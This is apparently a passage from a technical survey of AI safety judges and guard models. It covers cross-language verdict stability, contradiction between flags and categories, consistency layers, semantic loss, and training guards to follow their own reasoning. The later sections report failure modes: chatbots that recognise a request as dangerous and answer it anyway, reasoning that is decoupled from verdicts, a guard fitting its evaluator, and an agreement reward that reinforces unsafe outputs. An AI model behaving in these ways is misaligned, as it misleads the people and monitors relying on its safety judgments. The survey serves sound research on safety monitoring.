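| Explanation | 91.9% (0.80) | 98.7% (0.97) | 83.7% (0.67) |
| Cultural sensitivity | 88.6% (0.19) | 96.3% (0.75) | 86.9% (0.36) |

A judge's verdicts can be much more stable on one criterion than on another. Command-A's safety verdict almost never changed between languages, but its verdict on whether the response gave enough warnings changed in about 30% of comparisons between languages. Its reports therefore often changed in one field and stayed the same in another.

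In one case, GPT-4o-mini predicted a loan applicant's credit score without any caveat. Gemini judged the English version of the response safe but the Hindi version unsafe, explaining that a definitive answer in a regulated field needed a disclaimer. A human annotator agreed that the Hindi version was unsafe.

The judges ran at their default temperatures, so some of these differences would probably have appeared even if each judge had judged the English text twice. Translation errors may have caused others.

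Rewriting the English responses had a larger effect on some criteria than changing the language. Gemini's verdicts on whether a response explained its decision matched 63.9% of the time across rewritten versions, compared with 91.9% across languages. But one of the rewrites compressed the response to a sentence or two, which could remove the explanation and make a changed verdict correct.

### How 99.9% agreement can give an alpha of zero

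Gemini and Command-A have almost the same raw agreement on refusals, but their alphas are 0.86 and 0.00. Alpha compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the probability that two verdicts on the same response differ, and D_e is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from all the judge's verdicts differ. Alpha is therefore 0 if two verdicts on the same response differ as often as two drawn at random.

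With 300 responses in six languages, each judge gives 1,800 verdicts on refusal. Each response has 15 pairs of languages, which makes 4,500 pairs. If exactly one verdict is "yes", it disagrees with the other five verdicts on its response, so the observed disagreement, D_o, is 5/4,500, or 0.11%, and raw agreement is 99.89%. Two verdicts drawn at random differ only if one of them is that "yes", and the probability of this is 2/1,800, also 0.11%. Alpha is exactly zero because the two rates are equal, and these are the figures published for Command-A.

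Now suppose the judge also marks a second response as a refusal in all six languages. D_o stays at 0.11%, because those six verdicts agree. The pool now has seven "yes" verdicts, so D_e rises to 0.78% and alpha to 0.86. That matches Gemini's alpha, with raw agreement within 0.01 points of the published figure. The large difference between the two judges may therefore be due to one response.

The advice and decision queries produced almost no refusals, so they can't test how well Command-A recognises refusals, and its alpha near zero on them doesn't mean it is bad at this. On the queries about violence, where refusals were common, its raw agreement was lower, at 96.0%, but its alpha was 0.91. For GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts on advice and decisions, alpha is undefined because the judge gave the same answer every time, which makes both D_o and D_e zero.

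Vishnubhotla and colleagues calculate agreement separately for each criterion and don't count contradictions between criteria. They could have checked for at least one kind, because their prompt defines a complete refusal as unhelpful. On the queries about violence, Haiku's refusal verdicts matched in 93.7% of comparisons between languages, but its helpfulness verdicts matched in only 73.3%. So in at least a fifth of comparisons, the helpfulness verdict changed while the refusal verdict stayed the same. In any of these comparisons where both reports recorded a refusal, one of them also called the response helpful. That could be a contradiction, or the chatbot could have declined the request and offered a helpline, which the prompt allows a judge to count as helpful.

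## Models built so that some contradictions cannot occur

A designer can rule out some contradictions by building a consistency rule into the step that turns a model's raw scores into verdicts. The rule then holds for every text, even when the model judges it wrongly. The method comes from research on classifying genes and images, where the classes form a hierarchy and anything in a subclass must also belong to the parent class.

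### Taking the maximum over subclasses

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, start with an ordinary network that gives each class B a raw score h(B) between 0 and 1. They add a fixed layer that replaces each class's score with the highest raw score among the class itself and everything below it:

score(A) = max h(B), over A and all its descendants B

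In OpenAI's war-film frame, where "harassment/threatening" scored higher than its parent "harassment", this layer would raise the parent's score to match. A parent's maximum is taken over all the scores in its child's maximum, so the parent never scores lower than the child, and the subcategory rule holds whenever both use the same threshold.

Lowering the child's score to the parent's would also restore the order, and some earlier systems did this. Whether a system raises the parent or lowers the child can change the verdict. Suppose the unsafe flag scores 0.4, violence scores 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5. Raising the flag to 0.7 gives "unsafe, violence", while lowering violence to 0.4 gives "safe, no category". Both results are coherent, but which one is right depends on the message.

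### Why the maximum needs its own loss

Training a network through this layer with ordinary cross-entropy can push a score the wrong way. Take an insulting message that is harassment but contains no threat, and suppose the raw scores are 0.1 for "harassment" and 0.3 for "harassment/threatening". The layer outputs 0.3 for both. Cross-entropy charges −ln p for a class that applies and −ln(1 − p) for one that doesn't, so the loss is:

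−ln(1 − 0.3) − ln(0.3)

Both terms depend only on the raw score for "threatening". The derivative with respect to that score is 1/0.7 − 1/0.3, or about −1.9. Training moves a score in the direction opposite to its derivative, so it raises the "threatening" score even though the text contains no threat, and leaves the raw score for "harassment" unchanged.

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz replace cross-entropy with a loss that fits the layer. With y(A) equal to 1 if class A applies and 0 if it doesn't, the loss for each class is:

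−y(A) ln(max y(B)h(B)) − (1 − y(A)) ln(1 − score(A))

The maximum again covers A and its descendants. Multiplying by y(B) drops the subclasses that don't apply, so a high score on a false subclass no longer reduces the loss for its true parent. On the insulting message, the derivative becomes 1/0.7, or about 1.4, for the false label "threatening" and −1/0.1, or −10, for the true label "harassment", so training lowers the first score and raises the second.

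Ordinary cross-entropy causes larger errors in deeper hierarchies. If a false class with score h outscores n true ancestors, the derivative of the loss with respect to h is 1/(1 − h) − n/h, which is negative until h reaches n/(n + 1). In a judge where "threatening" sits under "harassment" and "harassment" sits under a flag, n is 2. Training on the insulting message alone would push the false "threatening" score towards 0.67, above a threshold of 0.5. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz proved in 2021 that under the new loss, the derivative from a single item never has the wrong sign.

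The 2020 network came first on 17 of the 20 datasets it was tested on, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Sixteen of the datasets are about gene functions, only one is text (a collection of Enron emails), and none concerns safety. The network's lead was mostly small (0.306 against 0.298 on one gene dataset, 0.756 against 0.724 on the emails), with one large gap on images of microalgae (0.758 against 0.530).

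An experiment in the 2021 paper separates the effect of the layer from that of the loss. On eight gene datasets, the average score was 0.244 when the researchers applied the maximum only after training, 0.242 when they trained through it with ordinary cross-entropy, and 0.264 when they used the new loss. Adding the maximum to a finished judge is enough to provide the guarantee, but the gain in accuracy came from the new loss.

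### Rules that contain "not"

The 2021 paper also extends the method to rules such as "if an image shows the abdomen, but neither the middle nor the upper abdomen, it shows the lower abdomen". The layer raises the conclusion's score to at least the lowest score among the conditions, and scores a "not" condition as 1 minus the class's score. The rules must not make a class depend on its own absence. Under that restriction, the layer returns the smallest set of labels that obeys the rules and contains everything the network predicted.

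So the layer only adds labels. If the network wrongly predicts "violence", the layer keeps the mistake and adds a wrong "unsafe" to it.

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz tested this version on 16 standard datasets, using an algorithm to find rules that fit the data. They compared it with four existing classifiers that had the same layer added after training. Its average precision on a set of medical texts was 0.866, against 0.823 for the best of the four, but on the Enron emails it was 0.704 against 0.708. Rules found this way may only be regularities in the data, so a designer who mined a safety judge's rules from labelled examples could turn an expectation into a strict rule.

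*GHiML* (2026) applies the 2020 network to images of the seabed and calls it the predominant framework for problems of this kind. A successor called CCN+, described in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026), adjusts the outputs in a fixed order so that each one fits the rules and the outputs before it. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) handles outputs with more than two possible values, such as a severity from 1 to 5. Its layer goes through the outputs in an order the designer chooses and gives each one the highest-scoring value that the rules still allow.

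When the fields conflict, the layer keeps the top choice of whichever field it decides first, so the designer who sets the order also chooses which field prevails, perhaps without meaning to. Suppose a judge's flag gives "safe" 0.55 and "unsafe" 0.45, and its category field gives "violence" 0.9 and "none" 0.1. If the layer decides the flag first, it picks "safe", which forces the category to "none". If it decides the category first, it picks "violence", which forces the flag to "unsafe".

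CASPER's results also show that guaranteeing coherence falls far short of guaranteeing correctness. In one task, a network had to find the path with the lowest total weight across a 30-by-30 map. Without the layer, 6.4% of its paths were valid and 5.1% were optimal. With the layer, all of them were valid and 12.1% were optimal. When Konathala and colleagues added the layer to a network trained without it, the figures were 100% and 11.5%, so the method doesn't require retraining. Older methods with the same guarantee, including CCN+, were too slow for this map, but a judge with a dozen fields and a few rules is a much smaller problem.

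### A flag above several harm categories

In a safety judge, the safe/unsafe flag is the parent and the harm categories are its children. If the flag and the categories share a threshold, the maximum rule prevents the judge from labelling content both "safe" and "violence", but the judge can still label content "unsafe" without assigning a category.

A designer can close this gap by computing the flag as the highest category score, or by adding an "other" category with the rule that if content is unsafe and fits none of the named categories, it belongs to "other". The 2021 method covers this rule because it allows rules that contain "not".

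This example uses two invented messages and a threshold of 0.5. Message 1 has raw scores of 0.35 for the flag, 0.72 for violence, 0.05 for self-harm, 0.10 for illegal activity and 0.05 for "other". Message 2 has raw scores of 0.80 for the flag, 0.30 for violence, 0.25 for self-harm, 0.10 for illegal activity and 0.05 for "other".

| Design | Message 1 | Message 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Safe (0.35), violence | Unsafe (0.80), no category |
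| Flag raised to the highest category | Unsafe (0.72), violence | Unsafe (0.80), no category |
| Flag computed from the categories alone | Unsafe (0.72), violence | Safe (0.30), no category |
| Flag raised, with an "other" category | Unsafe (0.72), violence | Unsafe (0.80), other (0.70) |

The "other" score of 0.70 is the lowest of four numbers: the flag's score of 0.80 and the three "not" scores of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.90. For message 1, the same calculation gives "other" a score of only 0.28, because violence already accounts for the harm.

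The two complete fixes have opposite results for message 2. Computing the flag from the categories discards the flag head's evidence and lets the message through. Losing that evidence is serious if the message is harmful in a way the taxonomy doesn't list, or if its probability is split among several categories. The "other" category keeps the message blocked, but gives a reviewer little more information than the contradiction "unsafe, no category" did.

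Counting "not" as 1 minus the score works only at a threshold of 0.5. Suppose an operator raises every threshold to 0.7 and a message has a flag score of 0.8 and a violence score of 0.4. The violence score is below the threshold, but so is its "not" score of 0.6. "Other" therefore doesn't reach the threshold, and the message is again labeled unsafe with no category. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz require a version of "not" that maps the threshold to itself. For example, the "not" score can fall in a straight line from 1 to 0.7 as the original score rises from 0 to 0.7, then in a steeper line to 0 as the original score rises to 1. A violence score of 0.4 then becomes a "not" score of about 0.83, and "other" gets the flag's score of 0.8.

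Published counts of contradictions between flags and categories are generally lacking, but *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It describes a guard, used by the Singapore government, that has six category heads and a separate flag head on top of a frozen text representation. On 43,075 texts from five benchmarks, the flag was unsafe with every category below the threshold in 4.19% of cases, and safe with a category above it in 0.70%. The contradiction rate was therefore about 4.9%, ranging from 3.7% on one benchmark to 10.6% on a set of texts in Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English). Raising the flag score to the highest category score would have removed only the 0.70%, so most of the contradictions need a different fix.

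Tan and colleagues note that computing the flag from the categories would remove the mismatch entirely, but they kept the separate head because it improved performance. They also call the mismatch conservative, arguing that no harmful text escapes moderation, but the counts don't support this. The flag was "safe" on about 300 texts in which a category head detected harm, and comparing the flag with the category heads can't reveal harmful texts that both missed.

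### Severity from a single risk value

A severity scale needs its own rule, because a judge with four separate outputs for "above level 1", "above level 2" and so on could return yes for "above level 3" and no for "above level 2". LionGuard 2 has two levels of severity for several categories, and Tan and colleagues require that the probability of level 2 never exceed that of level 1. They write this as a condition on two separate outputs, which don't satisfy it automatically.

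SafeAtlas Guard, the guard for images and text that Wang and colleagues trained on SafeAtlas-VL, satisfies the condition by construction. Its five levels run from "safe core" to "unsafe core" and come from the merged verdicts of three other judges. The severity head computes one risk value, r, and compares it with four thresholds, β₁ to β₄. The model learns the first threshold freely and gets each later one by adding a positive amount:

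βₖ = βₖ₋₁ + ln(1 + e^αₖ)

The logarithm is positive whatever value training gives αₖ, so the thresholds always increase. The probability that the severity exceeds level k is:

P(level > k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − βₖ))

A higher threshold gives a lower probability, so "above level 3" can never be more probable than "above level 2". For example, if r is 1 and the thresholds are −2, 0, 1.5 and 3, the probabilities of exceeding levels 1 to 4 are 0.95, 0.73, 0.38 and 0.12. Subtracting neighbours gives the probability of each level, from 1 to 5, as 0.05, 0.22, 0.35, 0.26 and 0.12, and the guard reports the most probable, level 3. It also reports a continuous score from 0 to 100, which is 100 times the average of the four exceedance probabilities, or about 55 in this example.

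Wang and colleagues soften the training labels because the borders between levels are vague. An item labelled level 3 counts as 53% level 3, 22% each of levels 2 and 4, and 1.5% each of levels 1 and 5.

On 5,000 held-out items, the largest model chose the exact level 71.5% of the time and came within one level 96.6% of the time. Five people graded 600 items in a separate study, and the model's level matched their most common answer on 59.8% of them, compared with 52.5% for the dataset's own labels. F1 averaged 81.2 over 11 outside tests of safe against unsafe, compared with 76.8 for the best other guard that could be run on all of them.

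The ordered head accounts for little of that lead. A version of the model that wrote one of the five levels as text scored between 77.9 and 78.7, depending on model size. Averaging the probabilities of the five written levels raised this to between 79.6 and 80.9, and the ordered head with softened labels reached 80.4 to 81.2. Training on only the two extreme levels gave about 68, so most of the gain came from training on all five.

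An operator can still create a contradiction by taking the flag from the continuous score and the severity from the most probable level. Wang and colleagues used score thresholds from 20 to 65, depending on the benchmark. Suppose the four exceedance probabilities are 0.45, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The most probable level is "safe core", with probability 0.55, but the score is 22.5. With a threshold of 20, the flag is "unsafe" while the severity is "safe core". Taking both verdicts from the predicted level avoids this.

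The category can also conflict with the severity, because it comes from a separate head. That head chooses among 15 harms and "none", and its formula doesn't use r. It was trained on safe items, for which the correct answer is "none", so it has learned to pair the two, unlike Qwen3Guard-Stream's category head. But if the severity head narrowly favours "safe core" and the category head narrowly favours "defamation", the guard reports both. The published category test can't show how often this happens, because it covers only the 3,900 items whose correct category is a harm, of which the model got 76.7% right.

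### Grammars for written verdicts

A judge that writes its report as text can follow a grammar, a set of rules about which words may come next. After "safe", the grammar allows only "None", and after "unsafe" it requires at least one category from the list. Software enforces this while the model writes by setting the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescaling the rest. A complete report therefore can't break the category rule.

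The grammar doesn't change the flag, because the model has already written it by the time the grammar rules anything out. Suppose a judge gives "safe" a probability of 0.55 and "unsafe" 0.45. Without the grammar, it would follow "safe" with "None" with probability 0.6 and with a category with probability 0.4, and it would follow "unsafe" with a category with probability 0.98. The 0.4 is a sign that the model's "safe" was shaky, but the grammar rules out a category after "safe", so the report reads "safe, None".

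Comparing whole reports gives the opposite verdict:

- Safe, None: 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33
- Unsafe, with a category: 0.45 × 0.98 = 0.44

Among coherent reports, "unsafe" now has a probability of 57%. With only two possible flags, software could compute this by running the model once after each flag. Semantic probabilistic layers, an older method that Konathala and colleagues compare with CASPER, do the equivalent for classifiers by rescaling over all the combinations that the rules allow. Konathala and colleagues also mention Ctrl-G, a system that guarantees that generated text meets given constraints. *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas by feeding separate label classifiers into a model that produces the labels in sequence and can enforce the rules as it does so.

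A grammar cannot enforce the reason rule. "The sender threatens to injure the recipient" is a well-formed sentence after "safe", and any list of permitted tokens that excluded it would also exclude correct explanations.

### What forced coherence hides

All of these designs can be criticised for removing evidence of errors. A layer that forces the verdicts to agree hides the contradiction that showed one of them was wrong, but may not correct the error. If LionGuard 2 derived its safe/unsafe flag from the categories, about 1,800 of the 43,075 texts would change from "unsafe, no category" to "safe, no category". They would then look the same as texts that both kinds of head had passed, so a reviewer would have no reason to check them.

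An operator can log the raw scores before the layer changes them. Message 1 would go into the log with a flag score of 0.35 next to the final 0.72, and software could send the message to a reviewer because the two scores differ. For a judge that follows a grammar, the operator would log the probability removed by the grammar, which was 0.4 in the example. Users would still get a coherent report.

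This reply is strongest when the designer adds the layer after training. The loss that Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz designed for the maximum changes what the raw scores mean. If a text is violent and "violence" already outscores the flag, the flag's loss depends only on the violence score, so training does not raise the raw flag score. In a small experiment with points on a plane, the parent class consisted of two regions, one of which was the subclass. When the regions were apart, the network took the parent's score from the subclass for every point in the subclass. When they partly overlapped, it did so for 85% of those points. In a judge trained this way, a low raw flag score beside a high violence score may be normal, and an alarm based on it would go off for texts that the judge had handled correctly. The designer may have to choose between the accuracy that the loss adds and raw scores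 that are useful to log.

Logging disagreements also requires two verdicts that can disagree. SafeAtlas Guard derives all its severity probabilities from one risk value, so they never conflict, even before the guard reports them. Similarly, a flag that software computes from the categories has no raw score of its own to compare with them. A designer who wants consistent reports but also a warning when the raw verdicts disagree could train a separate flag head, as Tan and colleagues did, and log its score without reporting it.

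## Training that penalises contradiction

A designer can also leave the output layer unchanged and add a penalty for contradictions to the training loss. The judge then learns to avoid contradictions, but it can still produce them on new texts. Tan and colleagues plan to explore training constraints of this kind for LionGuard 2, whose separate flag head sometimes contradicts its category heads.

### The semantic loss

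A general form of this penalty is the semantic loss, which is low when the model's outputs are likely to obey the rules. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define it by treating each output as an independent draw with its own probability:

semantic loss = −ln (total probability of the combinations that obey the rules)

Suppose a judge gives the debt threat a probability of 0.3 of being unsafe and 0.7 of belonging to a harm category. The category rule allows "yes" to both, with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and "no" to both, with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The total is 0.42, so the loss is −ln 0.42, or about 0.87. With p for the flag and q for the category, the formula is:

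−ln (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Xu and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant multiplier, this is the only loss that satisfies a set of axioms. One axiom is that making a rule stricter never lowers the loss. Another is that a rule about a single output, such as "the flag is unsafe", gives the ordinary cross-entropy, −ln p. The loss depends only on what a rule means, so two ways of writing the same rule give the same penalty. Penalties based on fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth, can change when the same rule is written differently.

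A safety judge with a dozen yes/no outputs has only 4,096 possible output combinations, so adding up the probabilities of the permitted ones is easy. For larger problems, Xu and colleagues convert the rules into a circuit that computes the sum more efficiently. Training then minimises the usual loss plus the semantic loss multiplied by a weight w, which the designer chooses.

The penalty makes sense only if the rule has no exceptions. Wang and colleagues gave SafeAtlas Guard three extra heads, each trained to predict the verdicts of a different existing guard model. Those guards follow different standards, so penalising disagreement between the three heads would train them to predict some verdicts wrongly.

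### When two wrong verdicts cost less than one

The semantic loss doesn't depend on the correct labels. The table compares it with the label loss (the sum of the two cross-entropies) for the debt threat, where the correct verdicts are "unsafe" and "violence".

| Flag's probability of "unsafe" | Probability of a harm category | Label loss | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
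| 0.98 | 0.02 | 3.93 | 3.24 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 7.82 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

A judge whose two heads both confidently miss the threat has a semantic loss of only 0.04, the same as a judge that gets both verdicts right. If only the category head misses it, the semantic loss is 3.24. The label loss normally makes the total higher for two mistakes than for one, but weighting the semantic loss by more than about 1.2 reverses this. At a weight of 2, the total loss is about 10.4 for one confident mistake and 7.9 for two. Two correct verdicts still have the lowest total loss, but a judge that can't learn to get both right may reach a lower loss by getting both wrong than by getting one wrong.

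The penalty can also work against a head that is right. When a harmful text scores 0.3 on the flag and 0.7 on the category, the semantic loss pushes the flag up and the category down equally, while the label loss pushes both up. If w is above 1.5, training lowers the correct category's score.

The more confident verdict pulls the other towards it. With the flag at 0.3 and the category at 0.9, the upward push on the flag is twice as strong as the downward push on the category. This helps if the more confident head is usually right, but spreads its mistakes if it isn't.

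The last row of the table shows another side effect. Two heads that both give 0.5 agree completely, but they pay 0.69 because independent draws from them would conflict half the time. The semantic loss therefore rewards confidence as well as agreement. *BiMind* (2026), which describes a misinformation detector with two heads, uses a penalty without this effect. It measures the distance between the heads' probability distributions with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over both directions:

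½ [KL(first ‖ second) + KL(second ‖ first)]

The penalty is 0 when both heads output 0.5 and about 0.34 when they output 0.3 and 0.7. It is also 0 when both heads give the same wrong answer with equal confidence, so the detector's loss includes a cross-entropy term for each head.

Rewarding confidence can be useful when labels are scarce. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, using a semantic loss to enforce the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. With only 100 labelled images, accuracy was 78.5% without the loss and 98.4% with it, because the loss also applied to unlabelled images. With every image labelled, accuracy was 99.34% without the loss and 99.36% with it. A safety judge could also learn from unlabelled messages, but it could satisfy the category rule by answering "safe, no category" every time, so the labelled examples would have to prevent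 that.

### More coherent outputs, slightly worse labels

Xu and colleagues also tested the loss on two tasks with demanding rules and fully labelled data. In one, a network marked the shortest path across a 4-by-4 grid with some connections removed, and the rule required the marked connections to form a single path between the right endpoints. In the other, it predicted how a person ranks four types of sushi from how they rank six others. The last column of the table is derived from the published figures, using the fact that an entirely correct output always obeys the rule.

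| Task and training | Individual labels right | Outputs that obey the rule | Outputs entirely right | Share of rule-abiding outputs that are entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, labels only | 85.9% | 7.0% | 5.6% | 80% |
| Paths, with semantic loss | 83.1% | 69.9% | 28.5% | 41% |
| Sushi, labels only | 75.8% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 37% |
| Sushi, with semantic loss | 72.4% | 55.3% | 13.6% | 25% |

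The penalty made outputs far more likely to obey the rule and more likely to be entirely right. Individual labels got slightly worse, which matters for a safety judge if an operator acts on the flag alone. Coherence also became weaker evidence of correctness, since a valid path was right 80% of the time before the penalty and 41% after.

Even with the penalty, about 30% of the paths broke the rule, whereas building the rule into the output layer would have prevented every violation. These tasks are much harder than matching a flag to a category, so the effect sizes probably won't carry over. Without the penalty, the networks obeyed the rule on 7% and 3% of items, while LionGuard 2's heads obey the category rule on about 95%.

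### Tying a request's risk to the risks of its parts

PerceptGuard is a safety judge trained with penalties for inconsistent risk scores. Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) built it in *Multi2AV-Safety* to screen video-generation requests, which can combine text, images, audio and video. A photo of a mosque and the text "show this building on fire while a crowd cheers" are each harmless alone, but together they can make a hateful request. A harmful recording can also be harder to notice beside several harmless images.

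During training, PerceptGuard scores the risk of each labelled part separately and then the risk of the whole request. Let r be the score for the whole, M the highest score among the parts and h the score of the only harmful part. Each penalty applies only when the labels match its description:

| Labels | What the penalty encourages | Penalty | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every part safe, whole harmful | The whole scores at least 0.2 above every part | max(0, 0.2 + M − r) | M = 0.15, r = 0.25: penalty 0.10 |
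| One part harmful, whole harmful | The whole scores at most 0.05 below the harmful part | max(0, h − r − 0.05) | h = 0.90, r = 0.60: penalty 0.25 |
| Every part safe, whole safe | The whole scores at most 0.05 above the riskiest part | max(0, r − M − 0.05) | M = 0.10, r = 0.30: penalty 0.15 |

The penalties treat the parts' scores as fixed, so they change only the score for the whole. Otherwise, training could remove the penalty for a missed harmful request by lowering the score of its harmful part.

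Satisfying these rules doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which the parts of a harmful request score 0.02 and the whole scores 0.22. The penalty is zero, but the guard misses the request because its threshold is 0.5. Jiang and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary classification loss, which pushes the score for every harmful request towards 1.

They also prove when a small penalty rules out a mistake. If the harmful part of a request scores 0.90, any penalty below 0.35 ensures that the whole request scores above 0.5, so the guard flags it. If the harmful part scores only 0.30, the whole can score 0.25 with no penalty. The rule carries the guard's assessment of the part over to the whole, even when that assessment is wrong.

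To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues trained one version with only the classification loss and another with the penalties added. Both trained on labels for the parts as well as the wholes. On their own benchmark of 11,024 harmful requests, the penalties raised recall from 71.43% to 76.24%. Among explicit attacks that mixed harmful and harmless parts, recall rose from 67.96% to 72.55%.

That benchmark contains no harmless requests, so a guard that flagged everything would have 100% recall. Other tests included harmless items. Average F1 rose from 87.44 to 88.60 on 24 request benchmarks and fell from 74.05 to 73.39 on eight response benchmarks. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, F1 fell from 83.47 to 74.71.

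Most of the response items come from one dataset, SPA-VL, for which Jiang and colleagues report error counts. After they added the penalties, missed harmful responses fell from 1,335 to 719, but false alarms rose from 3,132 to 4,404. Recall rose from about 81% to 90%, while precision fell from 64% to 59%. The guard flagged more responses overall, and its F1 score fell because the extra false alarms outweighed the extra detections.

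The training data may have contributed to this. The penalties applied to 8,118 of the 87,211 training records. Of the records that paired text with an image, 2,135 had two safe parts and a harmful whole, but only 3 had two safe parts and a safe whole. The penalties thus often pushed the risk of text-image combinations above that of their parts and almost never held it down. These labels concern requests rather than responses, but the two heads share a model, so a general shift towards flagging could affect both.

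The finished guard was also trained to write explanations and identify the type of attack, so its results don't show what the penalties alone would achieve. Its recall on the team's benchmark was 86.06% and its F1 on responses was 74.83. It wrongly flagged 8.55% of 550 harmless combinations, compared with 24.00% for GuardReasoner-Omni, another guard that accepts all four types of input.

PerceptGuard's penalties relate parts to wholes, not a flag to a category. The finished guard also labels each request as one of four attack types or as benign, which is much like assigning a category. In the training labels, every attack type goes with "harmful" and "benign" goes with "safe", so the attack type determines the flag. But PerceptGuard computes the two independently, and no penalty links them. To explain why the flag needs its own classification loss, Jiang and colleagues construct a case in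 which the guard gets the attack type right and the flag wrong on every request. This case also shows that the guard could return "safe, jailbreak".

### Training a guard to follow its own reasoning

*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the reason rule in a guard model that writes its reasoning before its verdict. It distinguishes two ways such a guard can break the rule. In under-enforcement, the reasoning identifies a harm but the verdict is "safe". In over-enforcement, the reasoning supports allowing the text but the verdict is "unsafe".

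A language model evaluates each report with two scores. Policy grounding measures whether the reasoning applies the written policy correctly to the text. Decision entailment measures whether the verdict follows from the reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10. The overall consistency score is a weighted average:

S = λ × grounding + (1 − λ) × entailment

A guard that returns "safe" because it takes the debt threat for a friendly reminder would score well on entailment and badly on grounding.

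DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, first writes the training examples. It receives the policy, a text and the correct verdict, and explains the verdict. Wang and colleagues discard examples whose consistency score is too low, which removes explanations that don't support their verdicts, and train the guard on the rest.

A guard could still learn to write plausible reasoning while reaching its verdict by other means. Wang and colleagues therefore add a loss on the model's internal activations. They intervene in the model to find the attention heads that matter most for writing the reasoning and for choosing the verdict. (Attention heads are components inside a language model that move information between tokens, not output layers.) They summarise each group's activity as a vector, and highly consistent examples supply a target for each. If a is the reasoning vector's deviation from its target and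 b is the verdict vector's, the loss is:

‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + η‖b − a‖²

The first two terms keep each vector near its target. The third adds a penalty if the vectors drift apart, but not if they drift by the same amount in the same direction. Another term keeps the model's outputs close to those it learned from the filtered examples.

In the paper's charts, filtering the examples made both under-enforcement and over-enforcement less common, and the internal loss reduced them further. The larger ConsisGuard model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 81.58 on five prompt benchmarks and 81.65 on five response benchmarks. It led GuardReasoner, a slightly larger guard that also reasons before its verdict, by less than one point on both averages (GuardReasoner scored 80.82 and 81.22).

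### Consistency and accuracy come apart

Wang and colleagues also trained versions without parts of the method, and compared the full method with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and KTO. DPO trains a model to prefer one output to another, while KTO learns from outputs marked as good or bad.

| Model and training | F1, prompts | Consistency, prompts | F1, responses | Consistency, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
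| 3B, without the distilled examples | 74.09 | 8.53 | 76.28 | 8.72 |
| 3B, without the internal loss | 80.59 | 8.20 | 80.43 | 8.36 |
| 3B, full method | 80.96 | 8.86 | 81.11 | 8.93 |
| 7B, DPO | 80.69 | 9.65 | 80.88 | 9.71 |
| 7B, KTO | 77.30 | 9.30 | 76.28 | 9.46 |
| 7B, full method | 81.58 | 9.36 | 81.65 | 9.42 |

DPO had the highest consistency scores but a lower F1 than the full method on both kinds of benchmark. Consistency and F1 diverged more in the smaller model. Removing the distilled examples left it more consistent than removing the internal loss did, but its F1 on prompts was 6.5 points lower.

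The consistency scores are uncertain. The paper reports the untrained 7B model's consistency on prompts as 8.02 in one table and 8.39 in another, although its F1 scores are identical in both. That unexplained difference of 0.37 is larger than DPO's 0.29 lead over the full method, so DPO's advantage in consistency may not be real. The gaps in F1 don't depend on the evaluator, so the 3B result still shows that two models can have similar consistency and very different accuracy.

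The scores also can't be converted into a contradiction rate. An average of 9.4 could mean that 93% of reports scored 10 and 7% scored 1, or that none contained a contradiction and many lost a point for a small gap. The scores mix consistency with correctness, because the evaluator is instructed to deduct two points for each type of harm that the reasoning misses, even if the verdict follows from what the reasoning does cover.

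Wang and colleagues used the same scoring method to choose the training examples and to measure the result, so the guard may have learned to produce outputs that this particular evaluator scores highly. They acknowledge that the evaluator may be biased and that more human checks would strengthen the results.

Another comparison suggests that correct reasoning contributes more to accuracy than a verdict that follows from it. When Wang and colleagues filtered the examples without the grounding score, F1 fell by 1.7 points on prompts and 1.6 points on responses. Without the entailment score, it fell by 0.7 points on both.

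### A reward for agreement alone

In *ACTR*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when training rewards only agreement, using chatbots that write a hidden "thought" before answering. In some languages, the thought often identified a request as dangerous but the model answered it anyway. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen3-8B paired a safe thought with an unsafe response in 14.0% of cases in Nepali and in none in English.

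Zhang and colleagues trained the models by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. GPT-4o-mini classified the thought and the response separately as safe, unsafe or invalid. The reward was 1 if both were safe or both unsafe, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the thought contained a plan to give a bomb recipe, the model received 1 for giving the recipe and 0 for refusing.

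For each request, the method samples eight outputs and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose five outputs have a safe thought and a safe response, one is unsafe in both, and two pair a safe thought with an unsafe response. The average reward is 0.75. Training makes the two mismatched outputs less likely and the other six more likely, and it reinforces the fully unsafe output exactly as much as each safe one. If all eight outputs are unsafe in both thought and response, every reward equals the average, so the rewards provide no training signal.

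A simple model shows why this reward can still improve safety. Suppose a share s of the thoughts are safe and the model refuses with probability q, whatever the thought. The expected reward is:

sq + (1 − s)(1 − q)

This expression also appears inside the logarithm in the semantic loss. Refusing more often raises the reward when s is above 0.5 and lowers it when s is below 0.5, so the best policy is always to refuse at 0.9 and never to refuse at 0.4. Training for agreement therefore amplifies whichever kind of thought is more common. If a safety judge's reasoning is mostly correct, this training would tend to correct the flag, but on a type of harm that the reasoning usually misses, it would train the flag to miss that harm too.

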